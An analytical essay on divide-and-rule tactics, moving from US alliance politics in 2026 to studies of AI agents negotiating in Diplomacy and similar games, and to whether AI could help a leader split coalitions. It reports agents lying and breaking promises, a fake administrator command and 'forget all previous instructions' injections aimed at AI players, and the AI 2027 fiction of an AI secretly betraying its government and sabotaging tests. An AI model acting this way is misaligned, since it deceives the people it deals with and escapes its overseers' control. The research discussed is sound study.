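Colby said the chosen allies were those that were meeting their spending commitments quickly, had forces to contribute and wanted to act. The guest list is hard to explain by any one criterion. By NATO's estimates, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania each spent between 3.4 and 4 percent of GDP on defence in 2025, compared with 2.4 percent for Germany. Small armies might explain the Baltic states' absence, but not Britain's. An official from an excluded country told Politico that his government was doing everything asked of it and was still trying to work out the criteria. His remarks appear in InoSMI's Russian translation of the report, *Теперь в НАТО участвуют только "послушные". Ключевые союзники вышли из игры*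 (2026).

Loyalty may explain some of the choices. During the American war with Iran earlier in 2026, several European governments refused to let the United States use their bases. Axios' *Europe braces for Trump's wrath* (2026) lists Italy, Spain, France and Britain among the targets of American complaints, though Britain partly relented. None of these four countries was in Kraków. In April, according to Politico, the White House had drawn up a list of allies that had and had not gone along with Trump's wishes. Before the NATO summit in July, Trump brushed aside a chart of rising European defence budgets, saying "I just want loyalty", according to Axios' *Trump's Iran grudge hangs over NATO summit* (2026).

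The administration publicly argues that allies should share more of the burden. It wants Europeans to take over most of the conventional defence of their continent so that American forces can go elsewhere, and says some allies have relied on American protection while spending little themselves. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said NATO would be "a two-way street". On trade, Trump justified the 2025 tariffs by America's large trade deficits, and Greer says the newest ones respond to subsidies, low wages and other practices that weaken American manufacturing. A government with these views could prefer separate talks simply because they give it more leverage, without caring whether its partners get on with each other.

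The meetings could still divide NATO. One diplomat quoted in The News International's *UK, France and Baltic states excluded from Pentagon-led NATO talks* (2026) called splitting the alliance into good and bad members dangerous for the United States and "existential" for Europe. Another diplomat, from an invited country, said the group would only prepare proposals for the whole alliance to consider. Colby has said he wants to pull the whole alliance along. The plan to admit the Baltic states supports his claim, since a leader trying to keep opponents apart would have little reason to widen the group. However, if a small group settles its views first, the other members may have to accept them or appear obstructive.

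Favoured allies sometimes lost out too. Colby praises Poland as a pillar of the new NATO, but earlier in 2026 the Pentagon cancelled a deployment of about 4,000 troops there.

The best evidence of a divisive aim comes from trade, where Bessent openly tried to discourage retaliation by offering to reward countries that held back. This does not show that Washington wanted its partners to quarrel. Other terms were meant to separate partners from China. Malaysia's agreement of October 2025 lets the United States restore its higher tariff if Malaysia signs a trade deal with a country that threatens essential American interests. In April 2025, Bessent had hoped to reach agreements with allies first and then approach China together with them. The tariffs probably made this harder, because they gave those allies a reason to improve their relations with China, as Canada did.

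### Greenland and the case for coercing allies

The dispute over Greenland ended in a signed agreement. In September 2026 the United States, Denmark and Greenland agreed on terms that allow a larger American military presence on the island, and the Danish parliament approved them on 19 November. Denmark's invitation to the Bergen Group came between the September agreement and the parliamentary vote.

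*Does Coercion Work as a Tool of Statecraft?* (Deni, 2026) uses the Danish case to challenge the common view that coercing allies is ineffective and breeds ill will. The agreement gives this argument some support. After Trump threatened Denmark with tariffs and refused to rule out force, Denmark signed a deal that expanded American rights and joined an American-led group instead of distancing itself from the United States. The 2025 tariff deals also give the argument some support, since allies responded to threats with large promises and almost no retaliation.

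Tabatabai and Drennan (2026), in *Understanding Trump's Coercive Foreign Policy*, see many costs and few benefits in the policy. They argue that constant coercion undermines the trust that makes allied commitments credible, and note that Denmark's intelligence service now describes the United States as using its economic power as leverage.

How much the threats achieved in Greenland depends on what Denmark would have given without them. Trump had said that the United States needed to own the island, which it still does not. A 1951 treaty already allowed American bases there, and in March 2025 the Danish foreign minister publicly offered to discuss a much larger presence under that treaty. The United States may therefore have threatened Denmark for more than a year to get something close to what Denmark had already offered. The threats may have secured better terms or a faster signature, but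 they also briefly united eight European governments against the United States.

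## AI agents that make and break alliances in games

Researchers have tested AI agents in games where players make private agreements that nobody enforces, and where alliances have to end because only one player can win. The agents lied, broke promises and often won, but it is usually hard to tell how they won. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that much of the research on language models in the board game Diplomacy deals mainly with how games end and neglects the negotiation.

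An agent has divided its opponents only if they were acting together, or were about to, and the agent drew one away by dealing with that opponent separately. A win alone doesn't show this, because the agent may have moved its pieces better or its opponents may never have combined.

### Cicero

In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Each turn they negotiate in private, then reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can rarely take a defended territory without support from another, so players need allies, but they are free to break their promises. The first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres wins.

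Meta's Cicero, announced in November 2022, was the first AI system to play Diplomacy at a human level. One model predicted each player's moves from the board and the messages so far. A planning algorithm adjusted these predictions, assuming that players look for good moves but stay close to ordinary human play, and chose Cicero's moves in response. For each conversation, the algorithm produced the moves Cicero intended to make and the moves it sought from the other player. A language model wrote a message to fit both, and filters removed messages that made no sense or would have hurt Cicero's position.

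Cicero played 40 games against people in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game.

Cicero may have owed its success at Diplomacy mainly to better strategy rather than negotiation, according to an analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues cited in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025). Diplodocus, a related Meta system, was also very strong in a version of the game without messages. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which covers professional players' encounters with both systems, includes the view that Diplodocus "really pushed the skill ceiling".

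Meta described Cicero as largely honest and helpful. It had trained the system to write messages that matched its intended moves, but Cicero could change its plan afterwards. Peter Park and colleagues disputed Meta's description. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, promised to defend England if anyone moved there, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. Napoleon made similarly incompatible promises over Hanover. Whether Cicero lied depends on what it was planning when it wrote to England, but England was misinformed either way. The example shows Cicero joining one rival against another, which is easier than breaking up a coalition that opposes it.

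### Language models in Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues showed that ordinary language models could play Diplomacy without the special training on human games that Cicero needed. One of their experiments resembles the problem of a leader facing a coalition. The other six powers all regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the researchers told the model playing Turkey to improve those relationships in a single round of negotiation. It had to write to some or all of the powers individually and try different approaches. Mistral-Small, a small model, played the other six powers. An attempt succeeded if a power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

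Lies succeeded 11 percent of the time, and both lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Turkey's most successful tactic was a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey, which succeeded 31 percent of the time. That trick exploits a weakness in how a model handles text and has little to do with bargaining.

So an isolated player could sometimes win over members of a hostile bloc with separate messages. But Duffy and colleagues recorded only changes in attitude, not whether anyone called off an attack or turned on a former partner. Turkey could also write to everyone at once, and the experiment did not compare this with writing to players separately. Turkey had only four units, so unlike a dominant power, it had little to offer as a side payment. The models date from 2025 and are now well behind the best, so newer ones might be more persuasive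 or harder to persuade.

The same researchers used AI judges to compare four models' promises with the orders that followed. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises, the lowest rate, and Kimi K2 broke 51 percent, the highest. The four models broke 60 to 78 percent of promises to join an attack or support another player's units, but only 10 to 30 percent of promises to stay neutral.

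Some of these broken promises may have been mistakes, because the models often got support orders wrong, whereas staying neutral requires no action. The difference could still help a leader that asks only for neutrality, as Germany did of the Soviet Union in 1939, because these agents kept promises of neutrality best.

Two episodes show the commitment problem between agents. Kimi K2, playing France, told Italy to withdraw two armies or face war. Italy complied, and France later invaded anyway. In another game Kimi K2 played Turkey, and OpenAI's o3, playing Russia, demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Turkey gave up the city although it could have defended itself, and Russia then took the rest of its territory. Duffy and colleagues chose these episodes as illustrations. In both, a strong player threatened a single neighbour that had no coalition to support it.

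Alliances may also restrain the player who is ahead. Other powers usually rated a model lower as its army grew, but o3 stayed on good terms with them. It had a clear lead in games without messages, but in games with messages it scored only slightly higher than Kimi K2, a difference that could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that friendly relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies.

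### Cooperate to Compete

Success in Diplomacy depends heavily on strategy, so *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler game in which bargaining matters more. Four players fight over 12 territories, ten of which form four regions. Each player's secret objective is to control two particular regions that do not touch, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border and the actions that involve them, so they cannot see the deals others make with each other.

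On each turn a player receives two troops, plus two for every region it controls. It may attack neighbouring territories, with dice deciding the result, and hold one private conversation of up to eight messages. It may also place up to two extra troops on opponents' territories as an immediate side payment. The player cannot use these extra troops itself, so the only drawback of giving them is that they strengthen a possible enemy.

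The study included over 1,100 games with more than 16,000 private conversations. In 82 of the games, one person faced three AI opponents. AI agents then took the person's place and played from the same starting positions, first with a mixture of six models and then with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest.

| | People | Mixture of models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
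| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to give troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Different opponents negotiated with | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

People bargained harder and gave away less. The difference between 56.3 and 67.6 percent is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, but the difference between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro is clear. The paper's introduction puts people's rate of completed deals at 73.5 percent, also well below the agents' rates. O'Neill and colleagues call people significantly less reliable partners than AI agents, but this too is clear only in comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

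Players could win without bargaining hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted first offers more readily than anyone else and promised the most troops, yet it won about as often as people did. It was like them mainly in that it talked to more opponents and was more willing to attack those it had talked to.

The researchers then changed one agent's instructions and left its opponents' unchanged, using 162 starting positions.

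| Change | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Deal with one opponent only | 16.7% |
| Bargain harder | 30.9% |
| Seek more troops from opponents | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

When instructed to deceive, the agent sent a deceptive message in 83 percent of negotiations, up from 21 percent, but it still kept 62 percent of its agreements, down from 71 percent. The gains came against opponents who kept accepting most offers, so they might shrink if everyone bargained harder or lied more. The three successful instructions worked about equally well, so the results do not show that deception is better than asking for more.

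An agent restricted to one partner won less often, which fits the idea that separate deals with several rivals are useful. But the drop could be chance, and having several partners could also help by providing more troops and information, even if the agent doesn't turn any players against each other.

One game that O'Neill and colleagues describe looks like divide-and-rule. Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it, rebuilt the alliance and used Blue's support. Yellow attacked Blue on turn 17 and won.

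Besides winning on the board, Yellow kept two potential partners apart and got one of them to fight the other. However, Blue and Green had not formed a coalition against Yellow, and the study does not count how often agents used this tactic. Secret objectives also made the tactic easier because Blue could not be sure how close Yellow was to winning, much as the bystander in Che and colleagues' model cannot tell whether she is next.

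### Three AIs against one person

So Long Sucker is a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players capture each other's chips, and a player who runs out survives only if another player donates some. Winning requires betraying an ally at some point. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a website, describes an experiment in January and February 2026 in which AI models played the game against each other and then against the public.

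In matches between AIs, Gemini 3 Flash won 70 percent of the games played in the longest version. It offered to hold other players' chips for safekeeping in an "alliance bank", promised to return them, and then declared the bank closed. In one game it told Yellow that they could win together, while planning in its private notes to ally with Blue against Yellow and then betray Blue. When four copies of Gemini played each other, they took turns peacefully and never used the alliance bank.

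People won 88.4 percent of 605 completed games, each with one person and three AIs. When an AI captured a pile and could eliminate another player's chip, it chose another AI's chip 86 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent if it had chosen at random among its three opponents.

The website describes this as people using "basic divide-and-conquer". The AIs failed to combine against the player who was beating them, but this does not show that people caused the failure. The AIs were each trying to win and had no coalition to break, so someone who said nothing and let them fight would have benefited too. Comparing the players who wrote to the AIs with the hundred or so who apparently did not would help settle whether the messages made a difference.

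The win rate may also be too high. Five in six people who took at least one turn never finished, although very few had lost all their chips when they left. The AIs were mostly small or cheap models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in *Cooperate to Compete* a few months later suggest that stronger ones can compete with people, at least in another game.

Twelve people tried to take control of their AI opponents with messages such as an order to forget all previous instructions. None of the AIs obeyed, but the fake command often worked on Mistral-Small in Diplomacy. The easiest way to detach an AI agent from its allies may therefore depend on which model it runs on.

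### Agents that share a computer

In most of these studies, the agents only negotiate. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), they also have other work to do. Five AI agents each have to rebuild a computer program by studying a working copy, and they share the only machine on which they can run it. In each round, they request an amount of time and a place in the queue, bid from a budget of 1,000 credits, and argue their case. They can also message each other privately. Each agent then ranks all five, including itself, and a scheduler combines the rankings.

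Three AI judges sorted the agents' behaviour into 21 categories, including divide-and-conquer. Kumar and colleagues define this as privately giving two agents inconsistent information to keep them from coordinating or to get the sender's way. In their comparison of eight models, it appeared only for GLM-5.2, in less than 1 percent of rounds.

This definition leaves out much of what Bismarck did. An agent that makes honest but different offers to two rivals may also keep them apart, and the judges would probably have recorded those offers as ordinary trades. Divide-and-rule could therefore have been more common than the judges' records show. The agents also needed it less than a leader would, because no standing coalition was keeping any of them off the machine.

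Coalitions themselves were much more common. The four models that formed them did so in 10 to 27 percent of rounds, often by agreeing to take turns. In one case, two agents tied, and one let the other go first in return for priority at the next tie. When they tied again in the next round, the other agent kept its promise. Three of the four models also formed coalitions that favoured a partner over outsiders with similar requests, in 2 to 6 percent of rounds.

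These coalitions depended on memory. GLM-5.3's rate of coalition formation fell from 27 percent to zero when it had no memory of earlier rounds. As in the repeated prisoners' dilemma, agents had a reason to keep their agreements when a partner could remember what they did. Even without a leader dividing them, the coalitions often broke down into bidding wars late in a run.

In one exchange between GLM-5.2 agents, an agent recognised that another agent's support was pivotal. Two agents had made equal bids for first place, and each said it would run out of time unless it went first. A third agent had bid more than either but was willing to go later. One of the tied agents told it, "you're the swing vote", and asked it to change its ranking. The third agent refused because the other tied agent had less than a second to spare. The agent that made the request had approached the pivotal agent separately,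 but it offered an argument and no payment.

Kumar and colleagues also gave one agent 500 more credits than the others, making the experiment more like a contest with a dominant power. A richer GLM-5.3 agent won first place in 45 percent of the rounds it entered while it had most of its budget, and in 11 percent of those it entered after spending most of it. For a richer GPT-5.6 Luna agent, the figures were 84 and 53 percent. The rich agents relied on high bids, and the results do not show them buying off coalition members. Luna agents formed no coalitions in the comparison of models, so a rich Luna agent may have had none to break.

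### How stable are coalitions of AI agents?

A coalition can fail even without an outside leader if its members would rather be in other groups. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested this in 2,400 trials with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Agents with different skills sorted themselves into groups, and the result counted as stable if no agent would rather move to another group.

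Larger groups have more skills between them but are harder to coordinate. In a worked example with three agents, one pair produces 0.21, or about 0.10 each, while all three produce 0.07, or about 0.02 each. Full cooperation is therefore unstable in this example, although nobody is trying to prevent it.

With ordinary instructions, the groups were stable in 41.8 percent of trials. Asking the agents to reason step by step raised this to 58.4 percent, and giving them a procedure for evaluating possible coalitions raised it to 73.2 percent. Guo and colleagues argue that consistency matters more than perfect judgement. If a group depends on five close decisions, and each agent repeats its choice 90 percent of the time, all five choices are repeated only 59 percent of the time.

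The 73.2 percent figure doesn't measure a coalition's chance of surviving a leader's offers, because nobody offered these agents anything to leave. A side payment changes what a member gains by staying, so a group that was stable before the offer may not be stable afterwards. Inconsistency could also make the leader's task less predictable, since an agent that chooses almost at random between similar options may leave for nothing or turn down slightly more than its reservation price. The models are also several generations old.

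Agents might do better if they could sign binding agreements. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) studies such agreements in a mathematical model, without testing any AI agents. Players can form and dissolve agreements, and those who sign a new one share the gain it produces. An agreement that covers everyone lasts once it forms, but it may never form, because players might hold out for a better division of the gain and keep making and ending smaller agreements.

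Fast automated negotiation belongs to the harder case, because members lose almost nothing by waiting for a better offer when a round takes seconds instead of years. Giving more weight to the next round made cooperation easier to sustain in the earlier embargo example, but in Heitzig's model it can make full cooperation harder to reach, because members lose less by holding out. The model also has no outside leader who could pay members to delay or refuse, so a complete agreement that lasts in the model might not withstand such offers.

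### Fixed rules, known payoffs and equal starts

In most of these games, players start with equal or similar resources. A player who gets ahead may face a coalition later, but does not start with enough money, territory or technology to buy off several opponents. The richer agent in SCARCE had only one and a half times as much as each of the others. A leader with far greater resources could pay more coalition members and risk making offers that fail.

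Players also usually know what the others want. In Diplomacy everyone competes for the same 34 supply centres, so a concession worth a lot to one player is often valuable to the player making it too. Bismarck benefited from concessions that mattered a lot to the other side and hardly at all to Prussia, such as supporting Russia's claim to a navy on the Black Sea. Secret objectives in *Cooperate to Compete* make players somewhat less certain of each other's aims, but a player only has to find out which two regions an opponent wants. Governments and companies have many aims, and their own members may disagree about them.

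A game's fixed rules limit both the leader and the coalition against it. The leader cannot invent a new kind of side payment or threaten a coalition member outside the game, and the coalition cannot write a treaty like Chaumont, with monthly subsidies and promises of help against a later attack. Players also cannot turn to a court or a powerful outsider to enforce a deal.

A state that accepts another's dominance may remain fairly safe and prosperous, as Bavaria did in Bismarck's empire, but a player who accepts a rival's victory in a game with only one winner has lost. Agents in these games therefore have less reason than states to leave a coalition for a permanent junior role. They also have more reason to distrust their allies, who must eventually turn on them to win.

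The game setting may also affect the agents' honesty. O'Neill and colleagues warn that an apparently harmless game can lead models to deceive and betray others in ways they would refuse if asked directly. An agent negotiating a real contract might behave better than it does in Diplomacy, or it might treat the negotiation as another game.

A more direct test would use the design of the human experiments by Landeo and Spier or Cason and Mui, with AI agents as the leader and the coalition members. The leader would be stronger than any one member but weaker than all of them together, and would have something valuable to offer them. Researchers could let it make separate offers in some games and only uniform offers in others, and count how many members left the coalition in each. None of the AI studies here made that comparison.

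## Would AI models of each party's interests make divide-and-rule more effective?

A leader that wants to break up a coalition has to find out what each member would accept, which members doubt each other, and which concessions it can make without giving up too much. Bismarck learned much of this from envoys, and Napoleon often guessed. An AI system could read everything a government had published, build a model of each minister, and test thousands of offers on those models before the leader sent a real one. Such a system might let a leader break up coalitions that would have held against Napoleon.

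### The case that they would

The argument, drawn from several writers, starts from the idea that a coalition most needs unity when its opponent is strong. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) model a movement against AI that replaces workers, and they apply the same model to the Napoleonic Wars. Two sides fight a series of battles until one has lost everything. Either side may split into parts, and smaller parts are less likely to win a battle. Against a united opponent twice as strong, the movement wins 33 percent of the time when united, 24 percent when split in two and 17 percent when split in three.

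Uniting requires each member to give something up, and any member can veto it. Going from three parts to one raises the chance of winning by about 17 percentage points here, so a member agrees only if victory is worth at least about six times what it gives up. Park and Tegmark give five reasons why a member might refuse. It may care little about the future, underestimate the harm it faces, expect to gain from the opponent's victory, think the opponent unbeatable, or think the opponent too weak to worry about. For example, a member that believes the opponent is ten times as strong as the movement thinks unity would add only about 6 percentage points, so it agrees only if victory is worth at least about 17 times what it gives up.

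A leader that knew which reason applied to each member could send each one a different message, or pay one of them enough to prefer the leader's victory. This is an inference from the model. Park and Tegmark's evidence includes corporate campaigns and public remarks by AI executives, which reached everyone alike, and they accept that the remarks do not prove an intent to divide.

One actor might also have much better tools for this than anyone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, points out that AI companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap. A few executives or officials might then have exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at strategy and persuasion. The report argues that if everyone had such abilities,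 different actors could still keep each other in check. The report is mainly about seizing power within one country, so applying it to a coalition of states or companies is another inference. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also considers whether a group could use superhuman strategy and persuasion to get others to cede power, but calls this "even more sci-fi" than an automated military coup.

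The leader's advantage might not need to be large. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that Spanish and Portuguese conquerors succeeded with technology, strategy and diplomacy that were only somewhat better than their opponents'. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule. Two years later, he made the final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean also found local allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with Cortés's allies and took control of the whole region.

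These conquests suggest that a small force can win by dividing its opponents, and that it does not need detailed knowledge of them beforehand. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he arrived. If the analogy holds, an AI that learned quickly during negotiations would be more useful than one that started with complete information about every party.

Readers of the essay objected that smallpox was responsible for much of the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had got far before the disease mattered, that it killed his allies too, and that Afonso succeeded without it. But Afonso seized ports rather than whole empires, so his success does not settle how much disease mattered in Mexico and Peru. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

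Kokotajlo also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast with an extreme example of a separate deal. In one of its two endings, the leading American AI, Safer-4, is loyal to its American masters, but the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, secretly doesn't care about China. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without its government's knowledge, and they agree to divide the resources of space according to each side's power. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let the Americans overthrow China's government in return for a few percent more of those resources. China's leaders hear only about a decoy treaty that seems to give both countries nearly everything they want. Two years later, China's AI systems sabotage the government's efforts to suppress protests, and a coup follows.

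Safer-4 makes a deal with DeepCent-2, the AI that advises a rival government. DeepCent-2 accepts much less than the government would, because it does not mind what the government loses. Count Holnstein, who took a tenth of Prussia's yearly payments to King Ludwig, was a milder case of an adviser who gained from a deal. Safer-4's deal works only because DeepCent-2 is disobedient. If every party's AI followed that party's instructions, the dominant power would have to win over the parties themselves.

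### What the leader saves by knowing every price

Suppose a coalition has ten members with reservation prices of 1, 2, 3, ..., 10, and the leader needs six of them to leave. If it offers everyone the same price, it must offer 6, and the six cheapest members accept for a total of 36. If it knows each member's price, it can pay those six 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 21.

This knowledge changes the outcome only if breaking the coalition is worth between 21 and 36 to the leader. Below 21, the payments would cost the leader more than it gains, even with perfect knowledge. Above 36, the leader can break the coalition without knowing who would accept what, and the knowledge only saves it 15.

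The saving depends on how much the members differ. In each row of this table, the six cheapest members have the same combined price.

| Prices of the six cheapest members | Cost with one price for all | Cost with individual prices | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 each | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 36 | 21 | 15 |
| Five at 1 and one at 16 | 96 | 21 | 75 |

So a well-informed leader is a greater threat to a coalition of very different members than to one of similar members. The figures overstate what AI would add, though, because leaders already know something about their opponents. If good diplomats could reduce the cost in the middle row to 25, a perfect AI model would save only another 4.

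The order of the offers can save the leader more than knowing each member's price does. Suppose that each member's price is what it would lose if the leader won, and that the leader approaches the most expensive members first. Even if the first four refuse, the leader can still buy the other six for 21, and will do so if victory is worth more than that. No early refusal can therefore save the coalition, so the members sign for nothing, as in the exclusive-contract model. Knowing the prices also makes the leader's threat to buy the last six easier to believe, because it would need only 21 instead of the 36 required if it had to offer them all the same price. Real people might not sign for nothing, since the first members in the Copenhagen experiment wanted to be paid.

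The leader might also use a model of the members' interests to find concessions that are worth more to a member than to the leader. If the leader could satisfy each of the six cheapest members with a concession at half the cost of paying them money, its total cost would fall from 21 to 10.5. Prussia gave up almost nothing by supporting Russia's claim to a navy on the Black Sea. Finding such concessions probably matters more than knowing members' exact prices, since a good enough trade can leave the leader no worse off.

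However, the leader also has to control what a member wants and be willing to give it up. Britain could not offer Mussolini French territory, and Putin would not give up his aims in Ukraine to please Merkel. A better model of the other side's interests would not have made either offer more attractive.

An AI model of each party's interests might have prevented some blunders, such as Napoleon's march through Ansbach in 1805 or Germany's refusal of direct talks with France a century later, if leaders had listened to its predictions. Predicting even roughly how other governments would react could have been more useful than calculating the exact payment needed to win over a government already willing to make a deal.

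### How accurate would the predictions have to be?

Suppose the leader knows which six members are cheapest, but its estimate of each price may be wrong by up to 1 in either direction. To be sure all six accept, it has to add 1 to every offer, which raises the expected cost from 21 to 27. If the estimates may be wrong by up to 2.5, the expected cost reaches 36, and the leader might as well offer everyone the same price.

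The leader could save money by accepting some risk of refusal. But if each of the six is 90 percent likely to accept, the chance that they all do is only 53 percent. It can replace a member that refuses, but the other four cost at least 7 each.

A shop that sets personal prices has an easier task than a leader trying to break a coalition. If ten customers would pay at most 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 for something that costs the shop nothing to supply, the best single price earns 30, while charging each customer the most they would pay earns 55. Misjudging one customer loses the shop only one sale, whereas a leader that needs six signatures and gets five fails to break the coalition and may still have paid for all five.

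The shop can also learn by trying different prices on thousands of customers. Governments rarely leave alliances, and the circumstances differ each time, so a leader's AI would have few comparable decisions to learn from. Meta's Cicero, by contrast, learned from many human games of Diplomacy.

A wrong guess about what someone cares about can be worse than no guess. In two experiments on appeals for donations, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently raised less than generic ones. Correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one of the experiments. A government might also take offence at an offer that misjudged its interests, especially if the offer suggested that its loyalty was for sale.

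Members also have reasons to mislead the leader. A member whose real price is 2 can act as though its price were 6, and once governments expect an AI to analyze their speeches and diplomatic cables, they can word them accordingly. The AI might detect some of this by comparing what a government says with how it spends its money. Competition between the members also limits how much they can exaggerate. The leader can turn to the member whose price is 7, so none of the six cheaper members can ask for more than 7.

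But if all six members hold out for just under 7, the leader pays almost 42, which is more than it would have paid by offering everyone 6 and refusing to haggle. Knowing the members' prices therefore saves the leader money only if the members believe its low offers are final.

Some members may refuse any price. If the four cheapest members in the example refuse, the leader has to buy the other six for 45. If any five refuse, the leader cannot break the coalition, and all it can learn from a perfect model is that it should stop trying. In laboratory experiments, some players gave up money to resist the leader. The stakes were small, but governments and their voters also care about loyalty and independence.

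### Does tailoring make AI more persuasive?

A leader can also reduce the side payments it has to make by changing what coalition members believe. In the stag hunt, a member that doubts its partner will accept a smaller payment to leave the coalition, so an AI that was good at making members doubt each other could save the leader a lot of money.

AI is already very good at changing people's minds in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems or people tried to persuade members of the public in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the policy questions, spent about eight hours preparing and earned more if they did well. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent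 supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to people, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The AI also affected behaviour in a fundraising experiment where participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated conversation, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

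The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it writes, not from tailoring its arguments to the listener. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to writing as briefly and slowly as a person, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Among the human persuaders, those who said they relied on stories, open questions or their partner's values were no more persuasive than those who said they relied on facts. They had chosen their own approach, so this is not a clean test of tailoring.

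More direct tests have had mixed results. In an earlier study by Hackenburg and others, reported by The Decoder, three ways of personalising an AI's arguments each made them less than one percentage point more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites research in which messages fitted to people's personalities or values did better than generic ones, but also large studies that found little benefit. So there is strong evidence that AI can persuade people, but only weak evidence that it needs a detailed model of each listener to do so. A leader could get much of the benefit by giving every member the same long list of arguments.

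The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. That would be a serious problem for a leader that needed a member to stay neutral for years, but less of one if the member only had to sign away a province or disband an army that week.

### Buying a government

These experiments tested people who had little to lose by changing their minds. A government that leaves a coalition may lose territory or its independence, and it has advisers who can take weeks to examine the arguments. Persuasion can change how such a government sees a deal, but the effect may not survive that examination unless the deal itself is attractive.

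Usually several people also have to agree to a deal, so an accurate model of one minister is not enough to predict what the government will do. The tsar rejected the treaty that his envoy signed in 1806, and paying King Ludwig did nothing to win over the Bavarian parliament. If five officials each had to approve a deal, and each was independently 80 percent likely to do so, it would go through only about a third of the time.

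However, a divided government gives the leader more people to approach. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-5 advises most senior American officials and subtly trades favours between them, for example by suggesting that a certain senator might support its agenda in return for help with something she wants. An AI that kept track of thousands of such wishes could find bargains that no human lobbyist would notice. These small side payments within a country would be hard to recognise as part of an attempt to detach it from its allies.

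*AI 2027* also describes a more open side payment. The American president wants to merge the country's leading AI projects. The heads of the smaller companies have reason to resist, but they agree to support the merger in return for concessions, including a place in the new project's leadership. The leading company's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. The president hardly needs a detailed model of these executives, since it is easy to guess that they want to keep some power.

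### Promises the leader may not keep

A member will value even a well-tailored offer less if it doubts that the leader will pay. If the members in the ten-member example think there is a 60 percent chance that the leader will pay, a leader that keeps its word has to pay 35 instead of 21. The leader might use an AI model to estimate how much each member distrusts it, but the model would not make the leader more trustworthy.

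AI might eventually provide a way to make binding promises. In *AI 2027*, the AIs Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 do not trust each other, so they design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose highest priority is to enforce their treaty. They also design computer chips that can run only this AI. The United States and China replace their old chips in stages, so that neither can gain an advantage by backing out halfway. Once most chips run Consensus-1, a country that tried to break the treaty would have to fight its own machines.

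Such a device would remove one of the main obstacles to separate deals. It would also help coalitions, because members could bind themselves not to leave. For example, they might adopt the agreement that protects the neighbours in Dal Bó's model, which states cannot use today because no court would enforce it. If both sides could make binding promises, the side that made them first would probably have the advantage. That might be the leader, because it can decide alone, while the members would first have to agree on terms.

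Both sides would also have to trust the device. In the same scenario, the Americans offer to prove that DeepCent-2 is disloyal if China lets them examine it. China suspects a trick and refuses, then has its older AI models run tests that Safer-4 designed. DeepCent-2 passes, but the Americans suspect that it sabotaged the tests. Real governments could easily have a similar argument over who built the system meant to enforce their treaty.

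### When the members have good AI too

A member with its own AI adviser could better estimate what its departure was worth and whether it was pivotal. In the ten-member example, it could work out that the leader's next-best option costs 7 and ask for nearly that much. It might also notice that the leader had promised the same thing to someone else. Allies that reported every offer they received to a shared AI would not have to depend, as Prussia did over Hanover, on their envoys talking to each other.

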